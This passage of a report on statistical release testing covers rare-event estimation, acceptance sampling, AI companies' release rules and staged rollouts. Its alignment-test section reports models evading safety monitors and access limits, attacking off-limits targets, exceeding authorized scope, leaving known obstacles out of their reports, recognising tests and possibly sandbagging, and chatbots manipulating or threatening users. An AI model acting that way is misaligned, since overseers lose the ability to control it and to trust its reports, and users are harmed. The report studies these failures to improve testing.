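Reichherzer and colleagues compared this extrapolation with importance weights applied to the same failures. In one case the true rate was 1.2 in 10,000. Extrapolation gave a figure 31% too high, but the weighted estimate was nearly 80 times too low, because the amplified model had written none of the programs that made up the original model's failures. A lab with only the amplified sample would not have known that these failures were missing. Extrapolation was also unreliable in another case, where it gave about an eighth of the true rate.

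A lab can also leave the model unchanged and spend more effort on replies that seem to be going wrong. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies, pause them at intervals, and group them by how likely they seem to end in the target behaviour. They copy replies in the sparsely filled groups and drop some from the crowded ones, without changing each group's total probability. For example, if one of 100 unfinished replies looks unusually toxic, they might replace it with ten copies, each with a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.01. The model then continues each copy separately.

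They prove that the estimate is right on average however they group the replies, but poor grouping makes it less precise. The method improved efficiency on several safety tasks, including one that measured how often a model wrote toxic stories. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach on a tiny model trained on children's stories. They repeatedly cut a story short, regenerated the rest, and favoured versions that were unusually hard to read.

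Many of these techniques require access to a model's internal workings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each of four stages kept the worst tenth, the last group would represent 1 prompt in 10,000, although no stage would have to measure anything rarer than 1 in 10.

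Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to study excessively long replies in ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and repetitive replies in the open models only. RareTrap needed as few as 200 evaluations. But it generates prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, so its probabilities don't apply to prompts from real users. They recommend using the probabilities only to compare models under controlled conditions.

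### Provable bounds

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. Unlike the estimates above, this bound is certain to hold, provided the replies are labelled correctly. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. The researchers search for harmful replies and add up their probabilities. The true chance can't be lower than this total, because any harmful replies they missed would only add to it.

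Researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and labelled a reply harmful if it named certain chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, their lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 2.4 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies and gave an upper bound of 5.2%, with 95% confidence. The true probability could therefore have been almost anywhere between those two figures.

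A high enough lower bound on a model's failure rate can prove that the model fails too often on a prompt. To approve a release, the lab must show that failures are rare enough, which requires an upper bound, and Nazeri and colleagues still obtain theirs from ordinary sampling.

### What the experiments counted

None of these experiments measured how often a chatbot threatens or manipulates its user. They used other behaviours that were easier to produce or label:

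| Work | What it counted | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Dangerous instructions, and bad answers to multiple-choice questions | Token probabilities, or many replies per prompt |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Offensive opening words and leaked passwords | Token probabilities; training access to improve forecasts |
| Kim and colleagues | Wrong answers in mathematics | Replies only |
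| Angell and colleagues | Harmful compliance, sycophancy and hallucination | Model weights |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code | Token probabilities from two versions |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic stories and other unsafe replies | Internal activations |
| Eshra and colleagues | Overlong and repetitive replies | Replies only |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Forbidden terms in replies to dangerous requests | Internal activations and token probabilities |

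Sycophancy is the closest to severe failure as defined here, but a flattering answer to one leading question is very different from manipulation over twenty turns. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to conversations by adding a simulated user and multiplying together the weights of the chatbot's replies. The product could make the estimate unstable. If the original model were half as likely as the unsafe copy to write each reply in a 20-reply failure, that failure would have a weight of about one millionth. A single failure that both models were equally likely to write would count as much as a million of those.

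For now, a lab could more easily apply importance sampling to the choice of conversations. It could replay more conversations about relationships or unusual beliefs, where Sharma and colleagues' findings suggest the risk is higher, and weight the failures by how common such conversations are. It would still need a random sample of the other conversations.

### Lessons from life-critical software

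Engineers who write software for aircraft and other dangerous machinery have long faced the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical testing can't establish that such software is reliable enough, because it would take far too much testing. For example, to show that software meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer more than 340,000 years, or 1,000 computers more than 340 years.

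The two NASA researchers also rejected two shortcuts. One was to predict future reliability from how quickly failures decline as engineers fix faults. The other was fault-tolerant software, which combines separately written programs so that one can compensate for another's mistake. Its key assumption is that the programs fail independently, and showing this for very rare failures is as hard as measuring how often they occur.

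A lab would make the same assumption if it multiplied a chatbot's failure rate by the miss rate of a screen that checks its replies. If the chatbot fails in 1 session in 10,000 and the screen misses 1 failure in 100, the combined rate appears to be 1 in a million. But suppose half of the chatbot's failures are slow manipulation, which the screen never catches. The combined rate is then at least 1 in 20,000, however well the screen catches more obvious failures.

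Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft in that a lab can run many sessions at once. Random testing can check a limit of one failure in 10,000 sessions, but at one in 10 million the objection to random testing still applies almost in full. Littlewood likewise found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

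A simple calculation shows how little a clean test proves by itself. Suppose the lab begins with no relevant knowledge and treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after n sessions without a failure, the probability that the next m will also be free of failures is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After a chatbot completes 30,000 sessions without a severe failure, the chance that it will complete another 30,000 without one is about 50%. If it is then released and handles 100 million sessions a day, the chance that it will get through the first day without a severe failure is 0.03%.

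One reply is that engineers can usually combine the test with earlier evidence, such as the record of similar systems. Suppose this evidence makes a lab 90% confident that its model fails in 1 session in a million, and leaves a 10% chance that it fails in 1 in 10,000. A test of 10,000 sessions with no failures would reduce that 10% chance to about 4%. If the lab had started out considering the two rates equally likely, it would have needed about 32,000 sessions with no failures to reach the same confidence.

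The earlier evidence is therefore equivalent to about 22,000 clean sessions, but only if it justifies 90% confidence. If the lab should have started at 50%, the model still has a 27% chance of being the bad one after the 10,000 clean sessions.

Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Safety standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A lab that can't demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10 million could still test for 1 in 10,000, and would learn of many failures it could prevent.

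## What do AI companies require before release today?

A lab can test whether a chatbot fails severely in more than 1 session in 10,000, but the test protects users only if a bad result stops the release. A complete release rule specifies what counts as a failure, what unit the lab counts, what failure rate makes it reject the model, what confidence level it requires, what sample it uses, and who can override the result.

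AI companies' most formal rules cover catastrophes, such as an attacker using a model to make a biological weapon. Their rules on harm to ordinary users are looser. OpenAI has published enough about both kinds of rules to show the difference.

### Rules for catastrophic harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits the company from deploying a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. According to its system card, Astra with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections, so a dangerous capability doesn't rule out a release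 if OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The policy covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Before release, OpenAI tests the model and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance as signs of a new tier.

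The fourth category, harmful manipulation, has no such tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand. That makes some sense for OpenAI's examples, which are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. These campaigns depend on what people set out to do with the model, which a lab can't observe before release. But when a chatbot manipulates the person it is talking to, the behaviour comes from the model, and the lab can look for it in test conversations.

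The threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident is also poorly suited to ordinary chats. Even 10,000 severe failures a day, some of them fatal, would happen to different people in separate conversations, so no single incident would come near the threshold.

The definition of loss of control in OpenAI's policy comes closer to describing the failures seen in Bing. It includes a model acting on its own in ways that would be extortion if a person did them, so a chatbot that actually blackmailed a user might qualify. But the tiers for this risk describe how capable and how deceptive a model is, so OpenAI can't use them to decide how many threats are too many.

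OpenAI's rules on persuasion were once stricter. On 16 April, Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI no longer required a test of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and had made it a voluntary consideration. Eight days later, the company began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A disinformation test would probably not have caught the flattery, so the formal policy probably had little to do with this failure.

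### Scores on challenging prompts

To test for harm to ordinary users, OpenAI relies heavily on difficult conversations collected from real use. It measures the safe completion rate, the share of cases where the model's reply and actions do not break company policy. It turns off its other safeguards for these tests to make sure that the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar". It does not say what score meets that bar.

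The card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, instead of setting a required score. OpenAI reports that Astra did as well or better across all the safety evaluations. It describes the one decline it mentions in its image tests, on hateful content, as "not statistically significant".

Finding no statistically significant decline is weak reassurance, because small tests often miss real declines. Suppose a lab gives 500 independent prompts to each of two models, and the true safe completion rate has fallen from 95% to 93%. The test would detect the fall only about a quarter of the time, compared with about four times in five if the lab used 2,200 prompts per model. A lab that releases whenever it finds no significant decline can therefore pass more easily by running a smaller test. Acceptance sampling avoids this by allowing fewer failures in smaller samples, so that users get the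 same protection.

Outsiders can't easily check for a gradual decline over several releases. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. It had good reason to change the tests, since newer models were getting nearly perfect scores on the older ones. But if each card compares a model only with recent ones, on a new set of prompts, nobody outside the company can tell whether today's model would pass the test that a model passed two years ago.

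The scores can also be wrong. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests incorrectly. If a lab has not set a fixed limit that the results must meet, it can update the table after such a correction without rechecking whether the model was fit to release.

### Messages or conversations?

Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI also introduced tests for failures that develop slowly, using long conversations with difficult simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. Of the tests in the card, these come closest to measuring severe failures as defined here.

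However, the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so it can be high even when many sessions fail. If 99% of messages are safe and each conversation has 20 messages from the model, anywhere from 1% to 20% of conversations could contain an unsafe message, depending on how the unsafe messages are distributed.

OpenAI uses a stricter measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In its multi-turn tests, the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. A model with an independent 99% chance of resisting each attempt has only a 37% chance of resisting all of 100 attempts. OpenAI could score the mental health conversations the same way, counting a conversation as safe only if every reply was safe. That would give a failure rate per session, although the simulated users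 would still be more difficult than average.

OpenAI separately tests how its models respond to users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. For some subjects, its rules are stricter for teenagers than for adults. For example, it trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers. A separate limit for a vulnerable group needs a maximum failure rate as well as a definition of failure. OpenAI counts more kinds of reply as failures when the user is a teenager, but it doesn't say how rare those failures have to be.

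### An estimate from ordinary conversations

OpenAI came closer to a usable release test in March 2026. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it tried out deployment simulation, in which the new model rewrites the last reply in ordinary past conversations. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with the harassment policy without any other safeguard.

The remaining 0.0466% is about 1 reply in 2,100. If the chatbot wrote 100 million replies a day, about 47,000 would break the policy. With ten replies per session, up to 1 session in 215 would contain a violation. Many of these violations would not be severe, because a reply can presumably break a harassment policy without threatening the user, for example by insulting somebody else at the user's request.

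GPT-5.4 had a 21% failure rate on OpenAI's challenging harassment prompts, about 450 times the rate in the pilot. A "safety bar" for harassment therefore can't be interpreted unless the lab also says which conversations it applies to.

The card's estimate was fairly accurate. It put the rate at 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies, and Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4. OpenAI had expected fewer violations in real use than in the simulation, because its other safeguards would stop some of them. A lab can allow in advance for an error of about a third.

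OpenAI used the pilot mainly to look for "potentially concerning regressions". If results in the most important categories had worsened more substantially, the company would have investigated further and become more cautious. But it gave no figure for how much worse the results would have to be, and did not say that any result would stop the release.

OpenAI could easily have added a rule. For example, to reject models that break the harassment policy in at least 1 in 1,000 replies, it could have checked 30,000 simulated replies and accepted a model if no more than 20 broke the policy. A model exactly at the limit would pass about 3.5% of the time, and one with GPT-5.4's estimated rate would pass about 95% of the time. These figures assume that the simulation is accurate and the grader makes no mistakes, so a real plan would need a larger margin. But the sample is small compared with the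 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's own study of the method.

OpenAI has already run a test of roughly the right size on its coding agents. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of Astra on more than 54,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding tool. A grader looked for misaligned behaviour, such as using privileged access without clear approval, and rated its severity. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol at severity level 3 or above.

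This resembles acceptance sampling in that the tasks came from real use, OpenAI counted them one by one, and it separated serious defects from minor ones. The sample was also larger than the 47,400 sessions needed to test a limit of 1 in 10,000 while allowing one failure. OpenAI cautions that employees' tasks differ from those of outside users, so the result is better evidence about the risks of using Astra inside the company than outside it. Again, the card compares the model with its predecessor without stating how many flags would have been too many.

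### Tests that can stop a model

OpenAI employees can now use a model only after it passes alignment evaluations, which test whether it respects the limits and intentions of the people it works for. Its use is then restricted for a period. The company introduced these steps after a security incident earlier in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI traced the incident to its tests of hacking skills.

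The Astra card includes a wider set of alignment tests. In several of them, the model meets an obstacle during a task and can either respect it or try to get around it:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety monitor that had rejected its command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
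| Caused a harmful or unauthorized outcome in a simulated workplace, under the default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI released Astra even though the model looked for a way around restrictions in almost a fifth of attempts in one test. That may have been reasonable, since most of those situations were low-stakes and OpenAI ran the test without safeguards that would probably have stopped the model in many of them. But it shows that a model can meet OpenAI's standard for release even if it fails an alignment test fairly often.

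The zeros are also weak evidence by themselves, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a model makes no forbidden attacks in 300 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 1% by the rule of three, and that limit applies only to the situations tested.

Later that month, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of its results on alignment tests. The company had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*).

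In April 2025, OpenAI launched a promising version of GPT-4o that had a behavioural fault. User ratings were good, and the only evidence of the fault was the impressions of a few testers. OpenAI had measurements of the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, another promising model, and cancelled its release.

The next release makes the standard harder to understand. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again reports tests by topic, including one for what OpenAI calls "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

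Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The outcomes may have differed for a good reason, either because the decline was smaller in GPT-6.2 or because the problem with authorized scope decided the earlier case. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard twice or relaxed it after losing one release.

These tests also concern agents that carry out tasks. A model could stay within its authorized scope, report its work honestly and still tell a frightened user that the neighbours are spying on them.

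### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Unlike OpenAI, it defined a level of manipulative ability that calls for a response. A model reaches this critical level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would likely cause severe harm.

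But a test of ability doesn't measure how often a chatbot manipulates people without being asked. Akbulut and colleagues found that frequent manipulation isn't always effective. A chatbot could therefore attempt it in many sessions and remain below the critical level, but users who are unusually easy to influence might still be harmed.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy has also tied safeguards mainly to dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons. The company does have evidence about harm in ordinary use, since its researchers worked on Sharma and colleagues' study of reality distortion in Claude conversations. The study's 0.076% figure is the kind a release rule needs, because it comes from a random sample and counts whole conversations. But that figure could rise tenfold without the model crossing a threshold for weapons expertise.

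xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, took the unusual step of publishing numerical limits. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it set two conditions for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It also had to lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe.

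With these limits, outsiders could at least tell when a model had failed. But a numerical limit isn't necessarily strict. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would have passed. The protection a limit provides also depends on how many queries the lab uses. Suppose a model answers 10% of restricted queries, twice the limit. To pass a test of 20 queries, it would have to answer none of them, which would happen about 12% of the time. It would pass a test of 200 less than 1% of the time.

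### The six questions compared

The table below sets these criteria beside the earlier example of a sampling plan, which allows two severe failures in 63,000 sessions.

| Criterion | What counts as a failure | Unit | Rate that forces rejection | Confidence | Sample | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, challenging prompts | Reply or action that breaks company policy | Reply or message | A "safety bar" with no figure | No fixed level | Conversations chosen for difficulty | OpenAI |
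| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 pilot | Reply that breaks company policy | Reply | None; a large rise leads to investigation | No fixed level | Recent ordinary conversations | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, catastrophic risks | Risk of severe harm that safeguards don't reduce enough | Model with its safeguards | None; based on tiers of capability | Judgement, with safety margins | Capability tests and expert review | OpenAI's leadership |
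| Google DeepMind and Anthropic, capability thresholds | Dangerous capability without adequate safeguards | Model | None; based on levels of capability | Judgement | Capability tests | Each company's leadership |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answering a restricted query, or lying | Answer | 1 in 20, or 1 in 2 for lying | No fixed level | Restricted queries and MASK | xAI |
| Example sampling plan | Threat, manipulation or other serious harm to the user | Session | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 63,000 random sessions | Nobody, if the model fails |

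The companies answer the first question best. OpenAI has detailed policies on what its models may say, and its graders can apply them to thousands of replies. It also has a suitable sample, at least in the GPT-5.4 pilot. It lacks a rate and a level of confidence, which are both needed to turn a measurement into a decision. Adding them would cost almost nothing, since OpenAI has already paid for the sampling and grading.

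xAI's limits have the opposite weakness. They include a rate, but the sample consists of benchmark questions, and neither limit covers threats, manipulation or the encouragement of delusions. A company that combined xAI's willingness to name a number with OpenAI's simulated conversations would have most of a sampling plan.

None of the companies' criteria in the table counts failed sessions; each applies to a reply, an answer or the whole model. A lab that adopted a limit on severe failures would therefore need to regrade its conversations to tell whether it met the limit.

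The last column is similar for every company because each one makes its own final decision. OpenAI gives the most detail about how it decides on catastrophic risks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The people who give safety advice are separate from those who decide, but all of them answer to the company that wants to release the model.

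### What the law requires

New laws require companies to write down their rules but mostly don't set the limits. According to CIO Dive, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, and the EU's code of practice makes developers responsible for reducing the risk of harm and requires technical documentation that officials can review.

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, and developers choose the thresholds they use to assess it. A company could publish its framework, follow it exactly and comply with the law without setting a limit on how often its chatbot threatens people.

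The EU's code goes further by covering harmful manipulation and calling for criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI presents the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of how it meets the code, so in its view an exploratory approach to manipulation with no defined tiers is enough for now. European officials may later disagree, but the code allows that reading because developers set the criteria themselves.

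The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulative techniques protects individual users more directly than the code does. But the ban applies to particular conduct and doesn't help a lab decide whether 1 manipulative session in 10,000 is rare enough for release.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes closest to addressing severe failures in ordinary chats. Since January 2026, it has required operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. Operators must also tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and every three hours they must remind users they know are minors to take a break.

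From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. It will be hard to judge safety from this number. Suppose two chatbots each talk with 10,000 suicidal users, and one refers 9,000 of them to a crisis service while the other refers 3,000. The second chatbot has failed far more people, but readers of its report could conclude that its users were in less distress. To measure failures, the law would have to require operators to sample conversations and count the users whom the chatbot should have referred but didn't.

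### The case for judgement

OpenAI says it decides whether a model has reached a new tier of catastrophic risk partly by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It gives several reasons for relying on judgement, some of them strong.

Tests can't show the full extent of what a model can do. Users may find better prompts or connect the model to better tools, so OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Because a model that passes may still have reached the threshold for being treated as dangerous, OpenAI leaves a safety margin. It has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out, which was more cautious than applying a fixed pass mark.

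Fixed rules can also become outdated. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

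A third reason is that AI lacks the engineering knowledge behind safety rules in other industries. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls these an "aspirational north star" for AI, and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in those industries because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

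These reasons, like Koessler and colleagues' doubts about risk estimates, are strongest for catastrophes. Severe failures in ordinary chats, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, are common enough to appear in a test of practical size, and OpenAI has already published an estimate of this kind for harassment.

OpenAI sets numerical requirements where it can measure the result directly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes controls at three stages, from research through internal use to public release. The company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Anyone who tests that system can tell whether it meets the requirement. A maximum rate of severe failures would be harder to measure, but it would serve the same purpose.

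### Objections to leaving it open

Holding back a model that has passed a test exposes users to no extra risk. But if a lab may also use its judgement to release a model that has failed, users have no guarantee that a released model passed. OpenAI's published reasons mostly support holding models back, since they concern why a good test result might be misleading. They give much less support for letting a company release a model after a bad result.

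Commercial pressure makes such releases more likely. Fortune reported that critics of the April 2025 framework objected to a clause about competitors, in which OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. For severe failures in chats, it would be a weak defence to say that a company's own caution achieves little once a rival's riskier product is available, because the existence of a worse chatbot does not help a user harmed by ChatGPT.

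Another objection is to comparing a new model with its predecessor instead of setting limits. Mowshowitz argues that as models improve, evaluations become more misleading and safety becomes harder, so a company whose new model only matches its predecessor's scores is losing ground. Mowshowitz also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. This may account for part of any improvement in its scores.

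OpenAI has warned that if Astra tried to underperform covertly on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to the newsletter Transformer. A fixed limit wouldn't solve this, but it would stop the company from relaxing the standard while the model got better at passing.

The broadest objection is that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) makes this argument while giving OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation supports both points. OpenAI gave up a model that it expected to be a major improvement, so it can act on internal test results against its commercial interest. But it relied on its own reading of its own tests, and it could have released the model without breaking any limit that it had published.

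## Can a staged release and monitoring replace testing before release?

In a staged release, a lab gives a new model to a small share of users, checks the results, and then gives it to more. OpenAI already prefers to handle manipulation mainly by monitoring after release. Real users provide evidence that no simulation can, but they also suffer the failures the lab is trying to count. If the lab decides in advance what results it needs at each stage, a staged release is a kind of acceptance sampling in which the sample grows until the evidence is strong enough.

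### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald set out the standard method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) explains the idea in plain terms. The tester chooses an acceptable risk for each of the two possible wrong decisions, then collects cases until they clearly favour one decision.

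Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two failure rates. For the chatbot, these are the AQL, p₀ = 1 in 100,000, and the lot tolerance, p₁ = 1 in 10,000. After n sessions with d severe failures, the lab calculates:

R = (p₁ ÷ p₀)ᵈ × [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵈ

R is how many times more likely these results would be if the model were at the lot tolerance than if it were at the AQL. Each failure multiplies R by 10, and each clean session lowers it by 0.009%. The test stops when R crosses one of two boundaries. RAC, a reliability centre of the US Department of Defense, gives Wald's approximations for them:

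- **Reject** when R reaches (1 − consumer's risk) ÷ producer's risk.
- **Accept** when R falls to consumer's risk ÷ (1 − producer's risk).

If both risks are 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. The lab can convert them into a simple schedule:

| Severe failures so far | Reject if the latest came by session | Accept if there are no more by session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32,700 |
| 1 | Never | 58,300 |
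| 2 | 18,500 | 83,900 |
| 3 | 44,000 | 109,500 |

One failure can't reject the model, because it raises R to 10 at most.

The sequential test's actual risks are about 5% for the consumer and 2.3% for the producer, almost the same as in the 63,000-session plan that allows two failures. But it needs only about 42,000 sessions on average for a model at the AQL, and 25,000 for one at the lot tolerance. Most of the saving is on good models, because a lab using the fixed plan could also stop at the third failure, which would occur after about 29,000 sessions on average for a model at the lot tolerance.

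Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with equally low risks needs fewer observations on average at either of the two rates. Individual tests can still run long. If a model fails in 1 session in 25,000, a rate between those two, about a quarter of its tests would run past 63,000 sessions. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2006) therefore sets a maximum sample size and accounts for that limit in its risk calculations. It also forbids inspectors to change the type of plan after they begin.

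ISO notes that sequential tests are slow when each item takes a long time to test and inspectors could test many at once. A lab can run thousands of simulated sessions in parallel, so before release it may prefer the fixed plan. After release, every extra session puts a real person at risk, so stopping early matters much more.

### Forty-three minutes and three people

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million sessions a day and the lab sends 1% of them to the new model. The new model then handles 1 million sessions a day and reaches 30,000 in about 43 minutes. If the model fails in 1 session in 10,000, about three people will suffer a severe failure while the lab gathers its evidence.

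By the rule of three, a lab needs about 3 ÷ p sessions without a failure to rule out a failure rate of p. A model that fails at that rate would produce about three failures in that many sessions, whatever the value of p. A staged release can therefore check limits on the failure rate that are too strict for most tests before release. At 10% of traffic, it takes just over seven hours to collect 3 million sessions, enough to test a limit of 1 in a million. The lab still has to grade them, and a model grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 3,000 good sessions.

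Sequential stopping helps most when a model is much worse than expected. If the model failed severely in 1 session in 100, the second failure would usually come after about 200 sessions, or 17 seconds, and the model would fail the test. A lab that completed all 63,000 sessions would expose about 630 people to severe failures.

These times assume that the lab recognises each failure immediately. In practice, a manipulative conversation may last for hours, and people must then check what the grader flags. If that takes two days and the 1% stage keeps running, the model will handle 2 million sessions, and about 200 of them will be severe failures if the failure rate equals the lot tolerance. The lab can avoid this by limiting each stage to a fixed number of sessions and pausing until it has graded them.

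A 43-minute sample would also miss most of the day, including late-night conversations in many countries. Giving the model 0.03% of traffic for a full day would still provide 30,000 sessions, but from a more representative group of users.

### Did those users agree?

In an ordinary staged release, the lab picks users at random and may not tell them they have a new model. Accepting a product's general terms is weak consent to a risk the lab has not described. A full release would expose these users to the same risk, along with everyone else, but the better comparison is with further testing on simulated users, which would harm nobody.

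After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, so that interested users could give direct feedback before launch. Volunteers at least know they are trying something unfinished. A lab could also exclude minors and tell volunteers what kinds of failure it is looking for.

But volunteers may differ from other users. In the earlier example, vulnerable users accounted for 3% of sessions and 97% of severe failures. If they accounted for only 1% of the volunteers' sessions, the measured failure rate would be about 1.1 in 100,000, roughly a third of the true rate.

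A warning doesn't necessarily protect people either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability and suspect that the chatbot may be flattering them, but don't know how much. These users quickly became sceptical if the chatbot flattered them far more than they expected, but some still spiralled into a false belief when it flattered them about as much as they expected. Real people may do better or worse than these idealised users, but the result is a reason not to treat informed consent as a safeguard. Volunteers also can't consent on behalf of other people who may be affected, such as a neighbour whom the chatbot persuades them to fear.

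### Screening every reply

Factories have another way to protect customers from batches that fail inspection. Under rectifying inspection, inspectors check every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. They also replace any defects they find in the samples from accepted batches. The average outgoing quality (AOQ) is the share of defective items that remains, averaged over many batches:

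AOQ = P(accept) × p × (N − n) ÷ N

N is the batch size, n is the sample size, and p is the defect rate on arrival. If inspectors make no mistakes, rejected batches leave with no defects, so the only remaining defects are in the uninspected part of accepted batches.

*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which inspectors sample 50 items from each batch of 2,000 and accept the batch if no more than 2 are defective. The average share of defective items in outgoing batches peaks at about 2.7%, when about 4.5% of arriving items are defective. If 10% arrive defective, the outgoing share falls to about 1.1%, because inspectors reject and screen nearly 90% of the batches. Dodge and Romig published one set of plans that limits this average and another that limits the risk from each individual batch. The second set needs larger samples, but a good average over many batches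 does little to help a customer who receives a bad one.

The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a classifier that checks every reply and blocks or replaces the bad ones. If the model fails in a share p of sessions and the classifier catches a share s of the failures, the outgoing failure rate is:

p × (1 − s)

A classifier that catches 90% of severe failures reduces their rate from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 100,000. At 100 million sessions a day, severe failures fall from 10,000 a day to 1,000.

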